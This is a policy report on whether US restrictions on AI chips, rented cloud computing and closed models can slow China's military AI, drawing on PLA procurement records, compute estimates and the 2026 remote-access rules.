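# Can Restricting China's Access to AI Chips, Cloud Computing and Models Slow Its Military AI in the Long Run?

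## What the United States restricts and what it hopes to slow

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. It has since extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and, in part, to AI models. American officials say the main purpose is to hold back the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. People disagree about how far the restrictions can do that over many years. The restrictions reach the PLA only indirectly, through companies, universities and data centers, and people mean different things by slowing China down.

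### Chips, machines, rented computing power and models

An AI chip does far more calculations at once than an ordinary processor. Such chips are scarce because they are hard to make, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Only a few companies can make them, and they also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor and is also in short supply. The computing power these chips supply is usually called compute, and nearly all of it comes from American designs. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts American firms' share of world capacity at 96 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 percent. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, had a small but growing share.

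Denying China the machines that make chips works more slowly, by limiting what Chinese factories can produce years from now. The most advanced chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds and which cost more than $100 million each. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), American pressure on the Netherlands that began in 2018 stopped a sale that would have given SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, its first EUV machine in 2019. Washington cannot run this control alone, because by the American Action Forum's figures, Europe and Japan account for nearly half of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

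A company can also use chips without owning them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), remote access generally means renting the computing power of chips in another company's data center. Export law deals mainly with things that cross borders, but rented chips stay where they are. Renting is easier for a government to reverse than selling, because a data center can cut off a tenant in a day, while a chip that has been sold keeps working for years whatever Washington decides.

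The United States also restricts access to some models, the AI systems trained on these chips. Some developers keep a model closed, running it on their own machines and letting customers use it over the internet. Others publish the model's trained parameters (its weights) so that anyone can copy and run it. No government can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so restrictions can work only on closed models. In 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. The American Action Forum reports that officials worried about the models' cyber capabilities and about a reported way around their safety limits.

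### Training, running and counting chips

AI developers need chips both to train models and to run them. In training, a developer passes a vast amount of data through many chips, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's parameters until it performs well. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished parameters to answer a question, sort an image or plan a route. A developer pays for a training run once, but the cost of inference grows with every user and query and, in a military, with every unit that relies on the model.

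Because chips differ in power, analysts express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. They can convert between chips using total processing performance (TPP), a measure in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, the rating in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Nvidia's newer B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so a thousand B200s are worth about 2,270 H100-equivalents.

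The unit does not measure memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as exactly one unit, although its larger and faster memory helps considerably in running large models.

### Licenses and lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls and issues export licenses, which permit an exporter to send controlled goods to a given customer. An application's chances depend heavily on the review policy BIS has set in advance. An exporter should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review officials weigh each sale on its merits. A change of policy can therefore make a practically unsellable chip sellable while it stays on the control list, as *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) did for the H200 in January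 2026. Licenses also carry conditions. For the H200, BIS required that the Chinese buyer have procedures for screening its own customers and that independent testers in the United States check the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The Commerce Department's Entity List names organizations to which exporters may send controlled goods only with a license, which BIS usually refuses. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it accuses of aiding the Chinese military, but being on that list does not block a chip sale. The Commerce Department gave the internet company Tencent permission to buy 150,000 chips even though Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

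Lists of names work less well where civilian and military organizations are hard to separate. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China draws on civilian companies and universities for military technology, so a chip in a civilian laboratory may end up serving the PLA. BIS cited this policy in its first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, as part of the case for restricting advanced chip exports to China as a whole.

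### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS issued that rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chip factories. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the technical thresholds for factories: processors at 16 or 14 nanometers and below, working memory at 18 nanometers or less, and flash memory with 128 layers or more. If a Chinese-owned plant made such chips, BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for sending it American equipment, and Americans needed a license to help it. Japan and the Netherlands adopted similar controls on their own chipmaking equipment soon afterward.

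Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the 2022 limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with its neighbors. On October 17, 2023, BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density, which relates a chip's computing performance to its size, and this brought weaker chips under the restrictions. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* lists the other measures: controls on more types of chipmaking equipment, 13 additions to the Entity List, and license requirements for 43 countries to stop goods from reaching China through them. BIS also restricted exports to third countries on behalf of companies headquartered in China. The National Law Review notes that BIS did not expressly say whether this included renting out the chips' computing power, which left room for data centers to develop in Southeast Asia.

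The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025, would have required a license to export advanced chips to any destination, with an exception for 18 allies and partners, a cap for many other countries and a presumption of denial for the most sensitive. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) also describes new controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule never had any practical effect. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS announced in May 2025, under President Trump, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

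In April 2025 the new administration began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to fit the 2023 limits, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licenses. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

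From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship to Chinese buyers, according to congressional documents reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Far fewer arrived. Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, made companies seek approval for each purchase, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong without Chinese permission to enter, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia announced that month that it had stopped shipping them. For much of 2026, then, China limited H200 imports more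 tightly than the United States did, so American policy cannot account for all the chips missing from Chinese data centers.

The latest restriction, a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends the license requirement to chips bound for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

### The stated aim and China's objection

The officials who introduced the controls were explicit about the military purpose. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the controls in 2022, its head, Alan Estevez, said his task was to "prevent sensitive technologies with military applications from being acquired" by China's military, intelligence and security services. His colleague Thea Rozman Kendler said China was using supercomputing and AI to surveil its own citizens "and fuel its military modernization". The uses BIS named included weapons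 of mass destruction, autonomous systems, and improving the "speed and accuracy" of military decisions, planning and logistics.

By 2026 a second aim, keeping American industry ahead, had become prominent. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the H200 sales in a bureau statement, arguing that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In June, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Holding back the PLA and keeping American industry ahead often call for the same measures, but American firms could hold most of the world market while the PLA still got the comparatively few chips it needed.

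After the November 2026 rule, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Washington had overstretched national security in order to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States applies its law to dealings between other countries. The commerce ministry made the same complaint and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China has so far held back, and a week later it extended a pause on its own curbs on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*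 interprets the extension as a sign of patience while Beijing deals with Trump directly.

### Four meanings of slowing

The American Action Forum advises policymakers to treat export controls as a way to slow China's progress, since the controls are unlikely to stop it, but this advice does not define what would count as slow.

Slowing China's military AI could mean delaying it, so that China reaches a given capability later than it would have without the restrictions. For example, if the PLA fields an AI system for planning air operations in 2030 and would otherwise have fielded it in 2028, the delay is two years. Nobody can observe the 2028 date, so every estimate of a delay depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the restrictions.

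It could also mean a gap, which is how far China stands behind the United States at a given date, whatever the cause. If American forces had the same kind of system in 2027, the gap would be three years. The controls would account for two of those years, since China would have been a year behind anyway. If the American program had slipped to 2029, the gap would have been one year, but the delay caused by the controls would still have been two. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls have worked, though people infer one from the other in much of the public debate.

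A third possibility is that China gets the capability on time but spends more money and engineers' time on it. It would buy weaker chips in larger numbers, use more electricity and pay smugglers' markups. This would affect the PLA only to the extent that the money or people had to come from something else it wanted.

Finally, the controls might limit how widely China can deploy military AI. The PLA would get a system just as good and just as early as it would have without the controls, but would lack the computing power to run it for as many headquarters, ships or drones at once.

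A control can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and AI Frontiers found roughly this pattern in July 2025. The restrictions on machines had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but the quality of Chinese models had hardly suffered, and they were about level with American ones on standard tests. Yet Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, had said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The evidence on deployment was mixed. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, but media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be idle, many of them in badly run state-backed data centers. The assessment predates the H200 sales, and AI Frontiers acknowledged that the difference in model quality might grow as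 American companies built larger clusters of chips.

A country short of chips can still train a model close to the best by using a large part of its supply for one training run. It is harder to stretch that supply when millions of people, or thousands of military units, want to use the model at once. Tests of model quality don't measure how many users a country can serve, so they are a poor guide to how large a force the PLA could equip.

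Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry faster, The Korea Times reports. Huang has a financial interest in the matter, but if he is right, a control that delays the PLA at first could help it gain later capabilities sooner.

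## How the Chinese military gets its AI and how much computing power it needs

American chips can help the PLA in two ways. Its units and research institutes can buy the chips or rent time on them, and it can adopt AI models that Chinese companies have trained on them. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, found evidence of both in PLA procurement notices. To stop the PLA from using the chips directly, Washington would have to keep fairly small numbers of them away from particular buyers. The models come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other civilian developers, so Washington can reduce the PLA's benefit from them only by holding back Chinese AI in general.

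### What procurement records can prove

Most of the public evidence comes from tenders, which are notices inviting companies to bid for a contract with a military unit or a university. A tender shows what the buyer wanted and sometimes its intended use. An award notice, if one follows, names the winner and usually the price. Neither notice proves that the supplier delivered anything, and classified contracts do not appear in these public records.

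Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied these notices several times. In public contracts from 2020, CSET could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs, and it found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) later examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers selected these from a larger set using keywords and a language model, then read many of them by hand. The PLA was asking for tools to support commanders' decisions, combine data from different sensors, find ships and submarines, and attack or defend computer networks. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that units were experimenting. The documents do not show which projects worked or whether the PLA adopted them.

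The largest count of chip requests comes from *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), which analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the business-intelligence company WireScreen. More than 540 of the records, from 2019 through 2025, named a particular AI chip. About 500 were attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware, according to *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* (Thubron). The A100, the H100's predecessor, appeared in 177 records and the H100 in 58, although Washington barred sales of both to China in 2022. Another 87 named the A800 or the H800, weakened versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and Washington barred in 2023. The buyers included the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, and the Cyberspace Force.

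WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which announced these findings, claims more than the records establish. Suppliers agreed to deliver chips on the military's terms, but the records do not document final delivery, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. The Wire China's *How the PLA has tried to get around chip export controls* includes the same caveat. Costello nevertheless told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. WireScreen also reports failed tenders and supplier shortages, so some of those 500 attempts certainly failed. The count could also miss some attempts, because military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from Chinese brands such as Inspur, and a notice that named only the server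 would look like a domestic purchase.

Patents are better evidence that someone has used a chip. In October 2025 BusinessWorld carried a Reuters review of patent applications from the previous two years. It covered the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry. Their academics mentioned A100s in 35 applications and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering applied for a patent on a system that detects targets in images taken from a distance, and said it had trained the model on A100s. Reuters could not establish whether the institutions had bought their chips before the ban.

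### Military-linked universities as buyers and tenants

The Straits Times' *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military* describes a Bloomberg search of procurement records and laboratory websites for universities that support the armed forces. Bloomberg counted only universities with substantial ties, such as joint research with the PLA or a place on the Entity List, and not those that had only hosted a campus visit by soldiers. It found seven such universities seeking H200s and more than 25 universities and laboratories using or seeking older Nvidia chips. The larger number is hard to interpret because the records go back to 2011, when no restrictions applied. Bloomberg found no violations of US export law and no sign of large orders. Many of the universities wanted a single server with eight chips.

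In November 2026 Reuters reported that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, had bought H200s the month before. The university does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Outlook India's *Nvidia H200 Chips in China* details this purchase, five contracts under which the university rented computing power, and other institutions' orders from the 26 records that Reuters reviewed. An earlier Reuters review, carried in NDTV's *Explained* (2025), found a request from a medical university of the PLA Air Force. The table lists some of these records alongside two that McFaul and Bresnick found.

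| Buyer | Date | Chips | Stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA unit | July 2024 | V100s or A100s, as part of 10 million rented core hours on a supercomputer | None reported | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA research laboratory | May 2025 | 16 H100s | Modeling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with language models | McFaul and Bresnick |
| PLA Air Force Medical University | August 2025 | 8 H200s | Language models for medicine and the monitoring of biological threats | NDTV |
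| Northwestern Polytechnical, cybersecurity school | January 2026 | Two rented servers with 8 H200s each, for seven months | Further training of AI models | Outlook India |
| Northwestern Polytechnical, another institute | April 2026 | At least 24 A100s, rented | Simulating structures and the flow of fluids | Outlook India |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800s | None reported | Outlook India |
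| Northwestern Polytechnical, management school | October 2026 | 2 H200s, bought | None reported | Outlook India |

The last four entries are contracts or purchases, which are stronger evidence than the requests in the first three. Chinese law requires a public buyer to check that a supplier can fulfill an order before it announces the winner. *China’s military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban*, a January 2024 Reuters review carried by The Straits Times, concluded that dozens of Chinese institutions had received restricted chips, usually in small batches. Many of the buyers listed here therefore probably received the chips they paid for, though nobody outside China has seen them.

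Renting is attractive at current prices. Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) for its two H200s, or some 437,000 yuan each. Its cybersecurity school rented eight H200s for seven months for 441,700 yuan, about the price of buying one. That comes to about 11 yuan per chip per hour, close to the 10 yuan that a supplier quoted to the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for H800s.

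Renting also hides how the chips reached the servers, because the contracts do not show where the servers were. Another company could have brought the chips into China already, or the servers could have been abroad, so that no chip had to enter the country. According to WireScreen, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force, which handles supplies and transport, awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for chip time to Paratera, a Chinese company that sells computing power. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, this would buy two million chip-hours, enough to run about 230 chips nonstop for a year.

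WireScreen traced 374 of the suppliers, many of them obscure. They ranged from large listed companies to one-person firms that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's published list of Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 of these partners had won bids since 2022 from military-linked buyers, including five of the Seven Sons and a PLA unit. Not all of those deals involved Nvidia products. Nvidia replied that any company may join its partner network and that joining does not mean receiving chips.

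### Models from civilian companies

The PLA buys much of its AI from companies that are not under US sanctions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Most of the top contract winners were still state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing defense ties. But of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of these were not under US sanctions. The 2,090 contracts with a published value totaled $535.5 million, which is small compared with a defense budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

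Language models have spread through the same market. DeepSeek's models are popular with the PLA, and because they are open-weight, a contractor can build them into a military system without DeepSeek's involvement. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of DeepSeek tenders over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

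McFaul and Bresnick describe several of these requests, including one for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. Another, made in March 2025 by a unit in Anhui Province, was for a cyber range, a closed network on which staff practice attacks and defense. It specified that DeepSeek and other large models should help carry out the attacks. An August 2025 request covered translation, document writing, and the analysis of flight paths and images. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the researchers had an interest in reporting a large speedup.

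These systems depend on American chips because developers use them to train the underlying models. DeepSeek trained its models on American chips, and The Wire China cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developers used Western hardware to train over 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that if the United States slows China's civilian developers, it will eventually slow the PLA too. In *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concludes that selling chips to civilian buyers will also help military ones, because no one can feasibly control the end use.

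A chip shortage seems likely to slow the PLA's AI, but by how much is uncertain. The PLA keeps every open-weight model it has already copied, so a shortage can only affect future models. If Chinese models fell behind, the PLA could use the best open-weight model from any country. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) reports that researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model, for intelligence work. Haver is unsure how far the PLA will integrate such tools or how effective they will be, since the PLA's own researchers warn that language models invent facts.

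### Nvidia's reply and the single server

Nvidia has responded to these reports similarly each time. In June 2026 a spokesperson dismissed as "silly" the idea that China's armed forces depend on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips at issue). The company says that China has millions of domestic chips to spare and that no military would want to depend on a rival's technology. It has also argued that restricted chips are useless for military purposes without support, software and maintenance.

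The last argument is weak, because Chinese workshops already have a growing business repairing advanced Nvidia chips, as Thubron notes. Whether domestic chips could replace the American ones depends on how fast Chinese factories improve. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official now at the American Enterprise Institute, told Bloomberg that for now the PLA has no real alternative to Nvidia's chips, which are better than Huawei's, and that Huawei does not make enough of its own. The patents suggest that military researchers have preferred Nvidia's A100s, though the Jamestown Foundation describes a contractor with large PLA orders that advertises computers built mainly on Huawei chips.

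An estimate of a few dozen chips is too low. Northwestern Polytechnical's rentals and purchase in 2026 come to at least 58 chips, and the Paratera contract could pay for a few hundred. WireScreen's largest case is a 396-million-yuan cluster of 474 machines for the National University of Defense Technology. That is about 835,000 yuan per machine, close to what Northwestern Polytechnical paid for two H200s, so the cluster could have had roughly a thousand advanced chips if most of the money went on them. The public records therefore suggest hundreds or perhaps thousands of chips. Nvidia is still right that this is a tiny share of China's computing power.

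But many military uses do not need a large share of the available computing power. Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said an eight-chip server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for autonomous weapons development or cyber operations, and that H200s would do the work much faster than Chinese chips. Some arithmetic supports his claim about the hardware.

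The PLA laboratory that requested 16 H100s wanted to use them with DeepSeek-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and a smaller one from Alibaba. While a model runs, the chips have to hold its parameters in memory. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can round each parameter to four bits, or half a byte. This lowers the model's quality somewhat but shrinks it to about 35 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the rounded model fits on one chip. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB and can run the full version with 500 GB to spare.

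The spare memory determines how many people can use the model at once, because the server has to hold data in memory for the text each person is working on. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model has the same structure as Meta's Llama and needs about a third of a megabyte for every token (a word or part of a word). So 500 GB has room for roughly 1.5 million tokens, or 150 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, which would be enough for a large headquarters.

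DeepSeek's full R1 model is about ten times larger, with 671 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it is slightly too large for the memory of eight H100s but fits comfortably on eight H200s, which have 141 GB each. This may be one reason universities ask for H200s a single server at a time. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on specialized material such as intelligence reports, takes more memory than running it. If engineers train only a small set of added parameters, one server is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model.

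Costello responded to Nvidia by asking how many advanced chips in PLA hands the company would consider acceptable. The question is fair, but it is also awkward for supporters of the restrictions, because a chip shortage does less to prevent uses that need fewer chips. If a single server is enough to adapt a model for cyber operations, the United States would have to stop almost every server to prevent it.

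### Guidance and image recognition

The restrictions mostly don't affect the processors inside weapons. A missile or drone carries its own computer, which must be small and tough and use little electricity. In the South China Morning Post's *New US export limits on AI chips won’t affect PLA immediately*, published in October 2023, the Beijing-based military researcher Zhou Chenming said that the PLA's active weapons ran mainly on ordinary 45- and 28-nanometer chips. American controls on processor factories apply at 16 nanometers and below, and China makes the older chips itself. Isaac Harris, who heads the Frontier Security Institute, told Bloomberg that putting a data-center chip into a weapon would be a waste of money. Militaries want data-center chips for research and for systems like targeting and data management, which run in buildings.

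Recognizing a ship or a tank in a picture also takes fairly little computing power. Developers must first train the model in a data center, as the Rocket Force university did with its A100s, but image models are usually far smaller than language models, and a trained one can run on modest hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, supports tighter controls but accepts that several applications of this kind do not necessarily need advanced chips. He writes that it would be unreasonable to expect the controls to endanger Chinese military AI across the board.

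Small platforms face a limit unrelated to American policy. PLA researchers quoted by the Jamestown Foundation point out that DeepSeek's R1 is too big to run on small autonomous vehicles. A drone that needs such a model has to reach it over a radio link, which an enemy can jam, and more chips in a Chinese data center would not prevent the jamming.

### Simulation, cyber operations and training new models

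Weapons designers can use almost any amount of computing power. To simulate air flowing around a missile, a computer divides the space into small cells and calculates what happens in each one over many short time steps. Halving the width of the cells creates eight times as many, and engineers normally have to halve the time steps too, so the calculation takes about 16 times as long. WireScreen's records include buyers working on nuclear explosion simulations and war games, and Northwestern Polytechnical rented its 24 A100s for this kind of engineering work.

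A shortage of chips would make weapons-design simulations coarser or slower, or force designers to test fewer variants, but not prevent them. Engineers also run many of these simulations on conventional supercomputers, which were calculating the effects of nuclear weapons long before AI chips existed. The calculations often use 64-bit numbers, which AI chips process much more slowly than the 8-bit numbers that suit language models. Controls on AI chips are therefore not a very effective way to slow weapons design.

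In cyber operations and intelligence, the number of chips needed depends on the volume of work. One Cyberspace Force unit required its A100-class servers to run Hashcat, a program that guesses passwords at high speed. Twice as many chips can make twice as many guesses per second. An agency that uses a language model to read intercepted messages needs about ten times as much computing power to read ten times as many messages. A few servers are enough to start with, but a military that wants to search everything it collects, or run thousands of automated intrusions at once, may well run short of chips.

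Training a frontier model takes far more computing power. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the leading American training runs at about 100,000 chips. If such a run took three months, the PLA laboratory with 16 H100s would need more than 1,500 years to complete it. No public evidence suggests that the PLA is attempting this. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models, so at the frontier, a shortage of computing power would affect the PLA only by weakening or delaying the models it can adopt from them.

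Even that effect is limited, because China does not need many frontier models. If one company builds one and publishes the weights, the PLA can use it too. CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans, and that it probably has them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can supply individual high-priority projects, but says the controls may hurt more if training runs keep growing.

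### Demand in a war

A shortage of computing power seems most likely to hurt deployment, where demand can rise sharply in wartime. During the 38-day air war against Iran in 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan and coordinate 13,000 strikes. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) puts the usage at 20 billion tokens a day. The think tank SCSP describes this as the peak, after a rise of 4,425 percent, which implies a starting level of about 440 million tokens a day. A military with only enough computers for peacetime use would have needed 45 times as much capacity within weeks.

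Still, processing 20 billion tokens a day takes relatively little computing power. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 2.8 × 10²¹ operations a day. An H100 running at its peak 8-bit speed could perform 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day. At a tenth of that speed, about 160 H100s could process all the tokens. A model ten times as demanding would need 1,600, and busy hours and long documents might raise the number to several thousand. By comparison, Huawei alone was reportedly due to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, according to Bresnick. The estimate of military demand is rough and covers only language models, but it suggests that the PLA could match American use in the Iran war without running into a national chip shortage.

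The Pentagon plans much wider use. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that the question now was how to extend such tools to over three million users (Stanley 2026). Suppose the PLA had as many users and each relied on AI agents that processed a million tokens a day. The total would be three trillion tokens a day, 150 times the peak in the Iran war. On the same assumptions, this would take about 25,000 H100s with the 70-billion-parameter model and 250,000 with the more demanding one. At that scale, the PLA would compete for chips with Chinese companies and their customers. Bresnick likewise expects that a lack of advanced hardware may constrain the PLA's ambition to use AI across all its missions.

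The PLA could also run short of computing power even if China as a whole has enough. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that computing power was a major bottleneck for spreading AI through the American military, even though American companies have far more of it than anyone else. The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for the 2027 budget year to replace scattered clusters of chips with integrated infrastructure, according to SCSP. Secret work generally has to run on secure machines, which a military acquires through its own slow procurement. The PLA presumably has the same problem, which export controls would worsen mainly by making each server harder to get.

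SCSP expects a war with China to demand far more computing power than the Pentagon now plans for, and proposes arranging in advance to use commercial data centers. Beijing could presumably requisition the data centers of Alibaba or Tencent with less negotiation. The PLA would then get first use of whatever chips China had, and civilian users and the companies training the next generation of models would have too few.

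## How customer checks on rented computing power work

A Chinese university barred from buying an American chip can sometimes rent one in another country. No chip crosses a border, so usually only the company renting out the chips can find out who is using them. The government therefore has to make that company check its customers. The United States has done this since November 2026, mostly by pressuring the companies that sell chips to foreign data centers.

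### From banking to cloud computing

Customer checks on rented computing power are modeled on those in banking. An American bank must verify a new customer's identity, keep the records and report suspicious transactions to the government. If the customer is a company, the bank must generally also identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and one person who controls it. Bankers call these duties know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

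Washington first tried to extend customer checks to cloud computing because foreign hackers were renting servers in the United States, launching attacks from them and abandoning them before investigators could respond. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

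Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the idea to AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that cloud companies check only customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that this would close a gap in the export controls and be more precise than controlling chip sales, since a government could limit how much computing power a customer used and suspend access at any time.

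President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, contained a similar provision for foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department combined both orders in one proposed rule. It would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and to make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help hackers. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office a year later. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reports on training.

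### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader power. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the chip controls, to let BIS require licenses for remote access as it does for exports. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Commerce Secretary must also find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

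The bill's definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, which would give cloud companies a reason to check their customers even before BIS wrote detailed rules. The bill itself would not forbid any rentals or require any checks.

The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators from both parties sponsored a companion bill, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, when Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* appeared.

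The AI Overwatch Act, which includes provisions on remote access backed by David McCormick, one of those senators, may now become law before the Remote Access Security Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the updated version as a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. That would go further than the Remote Access Security Act, which lets BIS decide whether to restrict anything. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the provisions have a good chance of becoming law, but in early December neither bill had been enacted.

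### Who must ask whom under the November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in mid-November without waiting for Congress, and put it into effect on November 19. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

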